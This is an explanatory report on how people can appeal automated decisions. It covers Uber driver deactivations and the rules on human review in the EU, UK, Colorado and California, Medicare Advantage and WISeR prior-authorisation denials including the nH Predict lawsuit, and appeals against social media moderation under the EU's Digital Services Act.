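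Regulators have concentrated on what the human must do. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation document, treats a decision without meaningful human intervention as solely automated. The draft's main requirement is that assessors have real authority to overrule the algorithm and use it when the case warrants, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced its final guidance in July 2025 in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which gives loan and job applications as examples. Under the guidance, assessors should also consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

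During the consultation, organisations pointed out that some algorithms are virtually impossible to follow, and so not transparent enough for an assessor. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* adds that they wanted the guidance's legal status made clear. An assessor can sometimes work around an opaque model by checking other evidence. Someone who cannot tell why software flagged a driver can still look at the map and ask whether a road was closed. If the only evidence is the score itself, the assessor has nothing to check.

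The Dutch regulator has also addressed software that only chooses whom to investigate, as the tax office's risk score did in the childcare affair. In advice to the government, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that agencies may select cases this way without specific legislation if they first examine and deal with the risk of discrimination and a human then makes a meaningful assessment. They must also reassess that risk periodically.

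### Britain keeps the appeal and relaxes the ban

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by computer alone without relying on one of the old exceptions, but they must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main remaining restriction on such decisions concerns sensitive data.

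The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, distinguishes such involvement from human intervention, which happens after the decision at the person's request. The distinction makes the law easier to follow, but an organisation whose decisions have meaningful human involvement still does not have to provide human intervention afterwards.

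Under the British rules, Uber could lawfully have let software close the first three drivers' accounts, but it could not have told them that the decision was final. The rules would not have helped the fourth driver.

### Rules that also cover decisions with a human in them

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also act to prevent similar decisions, which can mean changing the software or no longer using it.

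These rights apply when an automated system takes *or supports* the decision, so a driver keeps the right to a later review even if a human was involved early on. The directive comes closest to providing what the fourth driver lacked. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If a state misses that deadline, a driver cannot normally enforce the directive directly against a private company.

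Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in employment, credit and public benefits, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not require anyone to reconsider it. The article partly fills a gap that Metikoš saw in the original AI Act proposal, which contained no right to an explanation.

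The right in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but depends on it to determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether people can rely on the right before December 2027.

Colorado's SB 26-189, passed in 2026, replaces an earlier state AI law that never took effect. It applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, loans and health care. An organisation has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to explain the technology's part in it. The affected person can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Much will depend on how the state's attorney general, who enforces the law,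 interprets that phrase. A company whose system has wrongly turned down many people could cite it to refuse a review, because reviewing so many cases would be expensive.

California's privacy regulations instead let people opt out of certain automated decisions, including those about employment and independent contracting. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who understands the system's output, considers what the person submits and has authority to change the result. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these provisions.

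Replacing an opt-out with an appeal shifts work onto the affected person. Someone who distrusts the software can use an opt-out to avoid it from the start, but to appeal they must first receive a bad decision, recognise it as one and act. However, an opt-out does little for someone who had no reason to distrust the software until it refused them. California's rules also apply only where technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, so, like Article 22, they do not cover decisions in which a human is sufficiently involved.

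The table compares these general rules with the directive for platform workers. In the EU, social media users have separate appeal rights under the Digital Services Act.

| Rule | Trigger | Reviewer | Deadline | Remedy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Human at the organisation, able to change the result | Generally one month, extendable by two | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a right to contest | In force since 2018 |
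| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Same, but the law permits most such decisions | Human at the organisation | Generally one month, extendable by two | As under the GDPR, with information about the decision | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform decision that software takes or supports | Human at the platform | Two weeks | Reasoned reply; correction or compensation if the decision infringed rights | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
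| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a listed high-risk system | None | None fixed | Explanation | Main high-risk rules postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Unfavourable decision that software materially influenced | Human able to change the result | Explanation within 30 days | Corrected data and reconsideration, where commercially reasonable | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California regulations | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Human with knowledge of the system and authority | 45 days, extendable to 90 | Opt-out, or an appeal in its place | In force; compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

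None of these rules requires external review at the first stage. The reviewer generally works for the organisation that made the decision, so a person who wants an outside opinion has to go to a regulator or a court.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as well. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in November 2025, would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also make clear that a company can treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. PPC Land observes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text, which was still a proposal when Uber was fined. The amendment would bring the EU closer to the British position, where the law does less to prevent automated decisions and more therefore depends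 on the appeal.

### Cost, speed and token reviewers

Uber's own figures suggest that proper human review of deactivations for low ratings would have been cheap, although companies object that review is too expensive for systems that take thousands of decisions. Uber deactivated 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. If an employee had spent two hours on each case, the work would have taken 252 hours, or a little over six weeks of one person's time. Uber cited the small number of deactivations to argue that the fine was too high. Suspensions for suspected fraud may have been far more numerous, but Uber has not published a comparable figure for them.

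The objection is much stronger for decisions about individual fares. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* sets out a collective action that a foundation brought in 2026, claiming that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. The foundation's consultants estimated that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset were earning less per hour than before, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In British data the share was 66.7 per cent, with an average loss of £5,337. These are one side's provisional estimates, and no court has ruled on the claim.

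Even if the foundation is right, nobody could sensibly review every fare before a passenger gets into the car. A driver could instead ask a human to examine a month of fares and allocations for an error or an unexplained fall in pay. The foundation wants a broader remedy because an individual driver cannot see how the system treats everyone else. It asks the court to make Uber stop the practice, destroy the data it used and pay compensation.

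If software detects a driver inflating fares with long detours, waiting for a human to act could leave other passengers overcharged too. The British rules allow an immediate suspension followed by a review, whereas the Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide whether to suspend the driver. The stricter rule is reasonable for suspected detours, since Uber can refund an overcharged passenger more easily than a driver can replace a week's income. It is harder to defend where a delay could put someone in physical danger, unless the platform keeps staff available at all hours.

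Critics also expect companies to meet these laws with token reviewers, and experiments on how readily people defer to software give them some reason to worry. The Court of Appeal responded to this problem by making Uber substantiate its claims. To convince a court that its human reviews are genuine, a company could record what each reviewer read, how long each case took and how often the reviewers disagreed with the software. If they never disagree, the software might be making no mistakes, but the company should be able to prove this with an independent sample of cases.

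This answer works only if somebody brings a case, and few people do. A survey by the Dutch regulator, cited by PPC Land, found that almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a human. Enforcement is also rare and slow. The Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03 per cent of its data protection cases between 2018 and 2023, and the French drivers' complaint took about six years to produce the fine that Uber is now contesting. For a driver who needs to work next week, the directive's two-week deadline is likely to help more than the threat of a fine, if the platform tells the driver about the deadline when it closes the account.

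## Appeals against care denials in US Medicare Advantage

A hospital patient waiting for an insurer to approve a place in a nursing facility may need an answer by the next day. In the United States, many such patients are in Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of Medicare, which is the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or disabled. About half of all people on Medicare have a Medicare Advantage plan, which the government pays a private insurer to provide. For the rest, who are in traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly.

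### Prior authorisation and the software behind it

AcademyHealth (2026) defines prior authorisation as the approval an insurer requires before it will cover certain services, items or drugs. Nearly everyone in Medicare Advantage needs it for some types of care, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays or chemotherapy. The doctor's office normally sends the request with the patient's records, and the insurer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary.

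Software can approve a simple request without a doctor at the insurer seeing it, and send the rest to a human reviewer. It can also recommend an answer, such as how many days a patient should need in a nursing facility. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports that UnitedHealth's chief financial officer told journalists in July that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Stacie Sutter, who works for a firm that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, replied that this was technically true but that software determines which cases "enter the denial risk pathway". A doctor who sees only the requests that software did not approve may come to expect something wrong with them, though Sutter does not accuse the reviewing doctors of bias.

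After a denial, the patient or doctor can ask the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds its decision, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does nothing more. If enough money is at stake, the case can then go to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal court.

### Four million denials and 380,000 reversals

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, analyses counts that insurers report to the government. It finds that insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent, wholly or in part. In a partial denial, the insurer might approve ten of fourteen requested therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials.

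| Outcome in 2024 | Approximate number | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| Denied wholly or partly | 4,100,000 | 100% |
| Never appealed | 3,628,500 | 88.5% |
| Appealed | 471,500 | 11.5% |
| Reversed wholly or partly on appeal | 380,500 | 9.3% |
| Upheld by the insurer on appeal | 91,000 | 2.2% |

These figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved, so they cannot show how often AI gets a decision wrong. A bill in Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of such technology.

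The figures also do not measure how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong. If insurers would have reversed 80.7 per cent of them, the same share as for appealed denials, about 2.9 million more patients could have won an appeal. If only one in ten was wrong, the number is about 363,000. The true share is probably below 80.7 per cent, because doctors have more reason to appeal when they expect to win. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or pay for the care themselves. Michigan's unemployment agency eventually had staff re-examine fraud findings that nobody had appealed, but the Medicare Advantage figures do not include a similar review.

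Over five years from 2019, the appeal rate rose from 7.5 to 11.5 per cent, while the reversal rate stayed above 80 per cent. If the additional appeals had been much weaker than the earlier ones, the reversal rate should have dropped. This suggests that many of the denials nobody appeals could be won on appeal, although the mix of patients and treatments also changed over those years.

### When a reversal is not a mistake

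Some appeals may succeed because they supply documents missing from the original request. For example, a surgeon might request approval for a back operation but forget to attach the scan, and the insurer's reviewer might refuse because nothing in the file shows that the patient needs surgery. If the surgeon then appeals with the scan and wins, the case counts as a reversal even though the reviewer made no error on the papers available. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials stem from paperwork problems of this kind, and KFF accepts that missing documents could explain some reversals. Missing documents excuse the reviewer more than the process, since a phone call to the surgeon's office might have produced the scan without an appeal.

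Paperwork seems a less convincing explanation for how insurers handled requests for nursing facility care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), examined requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 per cent of requests for admission. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. Insurers denied 40 per cent of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes.

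UnitedHealth received 42 per cent of the appeals and reversed its denials in 99.7 per cent of them, according to Healthcare Dive, which attributes the high overall rate largely to that company. But for the overall rate to reach 95 per cent, the other insurers must have reversed roughly 92 per cent of theirs. When almost every appeal succeeds, a patient's access to care depends mainly on whether somebody appeals. Patients who win still spend extra days in hospital, which increases their risk of infection and their bill.

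The inspector general did not call the denials improper because the data could not show which ones were. Insurers could find out at little expense by taking a sample of the 82 per cent that nobody appealed and reviewing them as they would on appeal.

### Whether an outside reviewer makes insurers more careful

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 figures for Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care (in which private insurers run the public programme for people on low incomes) and the marketplace plans that individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act. Insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care and 43 per cent in marketplace plans.

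KFF calculated the 67 per cent for 2025 and the 80.7 per cent for 2024 differently, so the two figures do not show that the reversal rate fell. The 2024 figure pools the counts from Medicare Advantage insurers. The 2025 figure covers only the six largest, leaves out urgent requests, and averages the published percentages, weighted by plan membership. If two insurers have a million members each, and one grants 810 of 900 appeals while the other grants 40 of 100, pooling the appeals gives a reversal rate of 85 per cent, but weighting the two percentages by membership gives 65.

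It is safer to compare the three 2025 figures with one another. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that Medicare Advantage has the highest figure because it is the only one of the three programs in which a denial goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds it. This gives the insurer a reason to correct a weak denial first, whereas a Medicaid insurer that upholds one may face no further review if the patient gives up.

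Forwarding is a plausible explanation, but not a complete one. UnitedHealth reversed 81 per cent of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans, where no such rule applies. Within Medicare Advantage, where every insurer is under the same rule, Kaiser Permanente reversed 40 per cent and Centene more than 90 per cent. Reversal rates also vary by type of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14 to 86 per cent between insurers.

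Medicare Advantage members are older than most marketplace customers and need different treatments. They may also get more help from hospitals, which want to free up beds and have staff who know how to appeal. The reversal rate also rises when initial decisions get worse, not only when reviews get better. A more convincing test would compare a state that introduced automatic forwarding in Medicaid with similar states that did not, over time.

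Insurers also forward a case only after someone has appealed to them. The roughly 91,000 appeals that insurers rejected in 2024 therefore received an outside check, but the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed did not.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, sets out the claims and the progress of the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

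The dispute concerns nH Predict, software from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The software estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care. They also allege that the company knew patients won about 90 per cent of appeals against these denials, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

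The lawsuit is also the source of the "90% error rate" that social media posts attribute to the software. That figure is a reversal rate among people who appealed, and it has the same weaknesses as KFF's figure. The alleged appeal rate of 0.2 per cent is far below the 18 per cent that the inspector general found for nursing facility denials, perhaps because the lawsuit concerns decisions to end a stay, while the inspector general counted refusals to admit.

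According to the newsletter, internal naviHealth documents show a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the length the software projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 19-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff had more room in individual cases, but they had to offset extra days for one patient with shorter stays for others. Employees would therefore have had little real authority to disagree with the software.

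By September 2026, no court had found that nH Predict wrongly denied anyone care. Judge John Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that the plaintiffs could pursue their claim for breach of contract, because federal law did not block it. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it had built the software and whether it had meant the software to replace doctors. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other members. Humana faces a similar case over the same software. In a separate suit, plaintiffs accuse Cigna of letting its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, which would make the doctors' review nominal.

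The inspector general found that naviHealth denied 14 per cent of nursing facility requests, compared with 11 per cent when insurers handled requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers later reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's appealed denials, only slightly above the 95 per cent rate for all appealed nursing facility denials. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, connects naviHealth's figures with its use of an algorithm, but the study did not separate the software's effect from that of naviHealth's staff or instructions.

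### WISeR and contractors who earn from refusals

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, brought software-assisted prior authorisation to parts of traditional Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, covers about a dozen treatments, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS chose treatments it considers prone to fraud or waste. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that spending on one of them, skin substitutes for wounds, had risen nearly 700 per cent in two years.

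A private technology company reviews the requests in each state. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains how the agency calculates its pay for each refusal that qualifies:

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*

Here *B* is Medicare's average spending on the treatment in that area, and *d* is the share of claims for it that Medicare was already rejecting as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier *q* runs from 0.9 to 1, depending on the contractor's scores. If *B* is $2,000 and *d* is 10 per cent, a contractor earns $450 for a refusal if it has top scores and $405 if it has the lowest, but nothing for an approval.

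CMS has tried to stop contractors from refusing too many requests. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits the decisions. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the contractor. The contractor loses its payment if a resubmission within 120 days or a later appeal succeeds, and it pays to handle every resubmission.

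These rules give a contractor good reason to avoid refusals that will be overturned, but much less reason to avoid wrongful refusals that nobody will challenge. When nobody challenges a refusal, patients depend on the clinician's honesty and CMS's audits. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that CMS's actuary had warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". Paying contractors a fixed fee per review, whatever the decision, would remove that incentive.

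A formal appeal is also hard to get. It is available only after a doctor or hospital has provided the treatment and submitted a claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). If the contractor refuses to approve a nerve stimulator, the patient must find a hospital that will implant it anyway and risk not being paid. Most people will instead resubmit the request to the same contractor, which stands to lose its fee if it approves the treatment.

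Resubmission can work, but it takes time. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a report that about 62 per cent of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84 per cent after a physician had reviewed the initial refusals, so more than half of the requests refused at first later succeeded. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, had for years driven two and a half hours each way every quarter for a back injection. In 2026 he made the trip twice to get a single injection, and he skipped a third visit whose only purpose was to fill in a form.

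### The first results from WISeR

In the first three months, CMS sent warning letters to four of its six contractors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the letters through a lawsuit. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes a backlog of 459 New Jersey cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters, and the Washington contractor had sent some that were blank or incomplete. Without a letter, a doctor does not know what to correct in a resubmission. The New Jersey and Arizona companies, the only two whose replies are public, mostly blamed the rushed start. The letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

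Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first independent measurements of WISeR's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. From January to June, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the earlier level, and the other WISeR treatments by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that they found no significant change in services that did not yet need prior authorisation, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the drop.

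Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Appeal statistics will not settle this, because some of the missing patients may never have received a denial, for example if their doctor stopped proposing injections to avoid the paperwork. Researchers could instead follow patients with similar back pain in WISeR states and elsewhere, and compare their pain, opioid use and later operations.

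Congress may end WISeR before such a study is possible. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. Temporary government funding expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the programme.

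### Arizona's law and letters written by AI

Some states have tried to prevent wrong denials by requiring a doctor to make the decision. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to personally review any denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Because this review is part of the original decision, it could help patients who would never appeal. But the law sets no minimum review time, and a director with hundreds of files might still agree with the software almost every time.

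Jason Jameson, president of the Arizona Medical Association, told Medscape Medical News (2026) that Arizona's legal limits on AI do not apply to Medicare or Medicaid. People in Medicare Advantage and in Arizona's part of WISeR therefore depend on federal rules.

Patients have begun to use AI themselves. The Time magazine article *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents it as a way to contest denials. A chatbot can explain a denial letter, find the relevant coverage rule and draft an appeal in minutes, which removes one of the obstacles that keep the appeal rate low. Hospitals and doctors are also buying software that drafts requests and handles appeals.

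If such tools doubled the 2024 appeal rate to 23 per cent, and the additional appeals succeeded half as often as the existing ones, insurers would reverse about 571,000 denials instead of 380,500. The reversal rate would still drop from 80.7 to about 61 per cent. A falling reversal rate could therefore mean that more patients were getting their care.

The extra appeals would also take reviewers' time. DLA Piper notes that when CMS paid earlier auditors a share of what they saved, the auditors' denials led to a large backlog of appeals. Insurers that receive many fluent letters might use software to screen them, and a patient could then go through both stages before a human read the file closely. A well-written letter also won't help much if the insurer refused the request because a scan was missing, since the doctor's office still has to find and send it.

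## Appeals against social media moderation in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that has applied in full since February 2024, gives social media users two ways to challenge moderation decisions. Article 20 requires each platform to run its own complaint process for people whose posts it removes, hides or stops from earning money, or whose accounts it suspends. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. People who reported someone else's post can also use both routes if the platform left it up. Users must take a case to the outside body themselves, because platforms have no duty to forward it, unlike American insurers that reject a Medicare Advantage appeal.

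Most of these disputes are about a platform's own rules. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025 platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions to enforce their terms and conditions, rather than in response to reports of illegal content.

### A photograph and two levels of appeal

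Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes the case of a photographer in Czechia who takes artistic nudes. Facebook removed one of the pictures, although the photographer had blurred both nipples, as the rules of its parent company, Meta, require.

When a platform removes a post, Article 17 requires it to tell the user which rule it relied on, what facts it considered, whether it used software to find the post or make the decision, and where to appeal. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. The text published by the Council of the EU (2022) requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms from making those decisions by automated means alone.

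Supervision is a looser requirement than human intervention. A platform could argue that one employee overseeing thousands of software-drafted answers is supervising them, even if nobody looks closely at each photograph. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what Uber's staff had done in each driver's case, and evidence of what a platform's staff did in each appeal would be a good test here.

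In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals against moderation decisions or supply evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box to the appeals process and let users attach up to three files.

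In December 2025, the photographer appealed to Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin organisation certified under Article 21. Users do not have to complain to the platform first, but the Centre recommends it because the platform may reverse its decision. The Centre's account of this case mentions no earlier complaint. Its staff check whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions it makes with reference to human rights. They could therefore find that the photograph complied with Meta's nudity policy, but they could not set the policy aside as prudish. They recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

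Meta was free to refuse because these bodies cannot impose a settlement, although platforms must engage with them in good faith. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Tech Policy Press (2025) that Article 21 is easiest to understand as a right of appeal that ends in an advisory decision. Users pay little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user can go to court at any stage.

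### Millions of complaints and a few thousand outside disputes

According to the European Commission, users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint processes by February 2026, and platforms had reversed 30 per cent of them, nearly 50 million. Outside bodies handled far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed.

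Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* combines the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 39 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints for which they published an outcome. The reversal rate was 9.6 per cent at YouTube, 46.2 per cent at TikTok and 93.5 per cent at the online shop SHEIN. As with the insurers, a low rate may reflect good first decisions or weak reviews.

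These figures also depend on how carefully platforms count. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the same round of reports from eight large platforms and found problems with consistency and completeness at all of them. YouTube, for instance, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

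The eight platforms sent the Commission's public database about 630 million statements of reasons for their moderation decisions in those six months. If all 45.3 million complaints had concerned those decisions, people would have contested about 7 per cent of them. The true share was probably lower, since some complaints were about shops. Users took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the same period, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

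One reason is that few people know the outside bodies exist. Platforms must tell users about them, but Appeals Centre Europe complained in its *Transparency Report* (2025) that platforms were keeping them "Europe's best-kept secret". Choosing between the bodies is also confusing. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine, each with its own languages and subjects. Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes about illegal content. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) opened a separate service for those disputes in September.

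### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning they fell within its scope and included enough information. The centre turned away disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation and copyright, among others. By the end of March it had decided 10,285 cases, taking 65 days on average.

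| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's decision upheld after review | 1,193 | 11.6% |
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 | 16.7% |
| Default decision for the user, without the content | 7,378 | 71.7% |

When a dispute is eligible, the Centre asks the platform for the post. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour without having seen the post. A court can do something similar when a defendant fails to appear, but its judgment is enforceable. The Centre cannot make the platform restore the post, so the platform may ignore the decision.

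Adding the default decisions to the 1,714 reviewed cases would give a reversal rate of 88 per cent, but nobody had examined most of the decisions counted as "overturned". The same problem affects other published rates. User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases, but in only 72.1 per cent of those it reviewed on substance. Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5 per cent of the outside disputes decided in late 2025, probably in part because of default decisions.

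People with suspended accounts fared worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes to the Centre, but it received the content and reviewed the decision in fewer than 150, overturning about a third of those. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes said they could not find the post, or instead sent the short biography from the user's profile, which was of little use.

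Some banned users had more success going through journalists. More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about banned accounts, according to its report *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*, on MyJoyOnline. Meta often lifted a ban when the BBC raised it, but users were lucky if the broadcaster took up their case.

The situation has since improved somewhat. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* covers the Centre's next report, for October 2025 to September 2026, which overlaps with the earlier one by six months. The number of suspensions the Centre could review rose from about 10 in May 2026 to nearly 100 in September. In one case, Meta had banned an Italian shop's Instagram account for counterfeiting, although the shop appeared to be real and its goods authentic. Google, which owns YouTube, had supplied two of the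 more than 850 items the Centre requested.

### Why 59 per cent is not an error rate

In the 2,907 cases where the Centre saw the content, it overturned 59 per cent of the platforms' decisions. Like the Medicare Advantage figures, this rate covers only decisions that somebody disputed. A hypothetical platform might remove a million posts, 20,000 of them wrongly. If 590 of the people it wronged and 410 of the others appealed to an outside body that judged every case correctly, the body would overturn 59 per cent of the decisions it saw, even though only 2 per cent of all the removals were wrong. If the platform had made only 2,000 mistakes and the same thousand people had appealed, the reversal rate would still be 59 per cent. Complaint records can help researchers set bounds on a platform's error rate, but only with further information about the decisions nobody contested.

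The 59 per cent also combines very different disputes:

| What the user wanted | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of someone else's content | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Return of their own content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Return of their account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Nearly three-quarters of the reviewed cases were about posts that a platform had left up. The Centre can often view these posts through the link the user provides, but it depends on the platform for access to posts that have been removed. Campaign groups also submit disputes about posts left up in large batches. Three groups that monitor hate speech accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68 per cent of them. The 59 per cent figure therefore does not show how likely a user is to win an appeal against an account suspension.

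A successful dispute about a post the platform left up can also harm the post's author, who took no part in it. The parties are the platform and the person who complained, so the author may first hear of the dispute when the post disappears. The author can then complain to the platform, but Article 21 lets a platform refuse to engage with an outside body if a dispute about the same content and the same grounds has already been resolved. That could leave the author with only the platform's own process and the courts.

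In the newer report, the reversal rate for reviewed cases was 74 per cent. Some of the rise came from scam cases, which the Centre began accepting in December 2025. It found that 86 per cent of about 1,000 reported scam posts broke the platforms' rules. The reversal rate for the other 4,000 or so cases was still about 71 per cent. Platforms may have become worse at applying their rules, or users and campaign groups better at choosing cases.

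### Bots and volunteer moderators on Reddit

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when human moderators revisit a machine's decisions, whether or not anyone appeals. They collected 4.3 million moderation log entries, covering five years, from 24 Reddit communities. Volunteers run these communities with the help of bots, which may remove a comment just because it contains a listed word.

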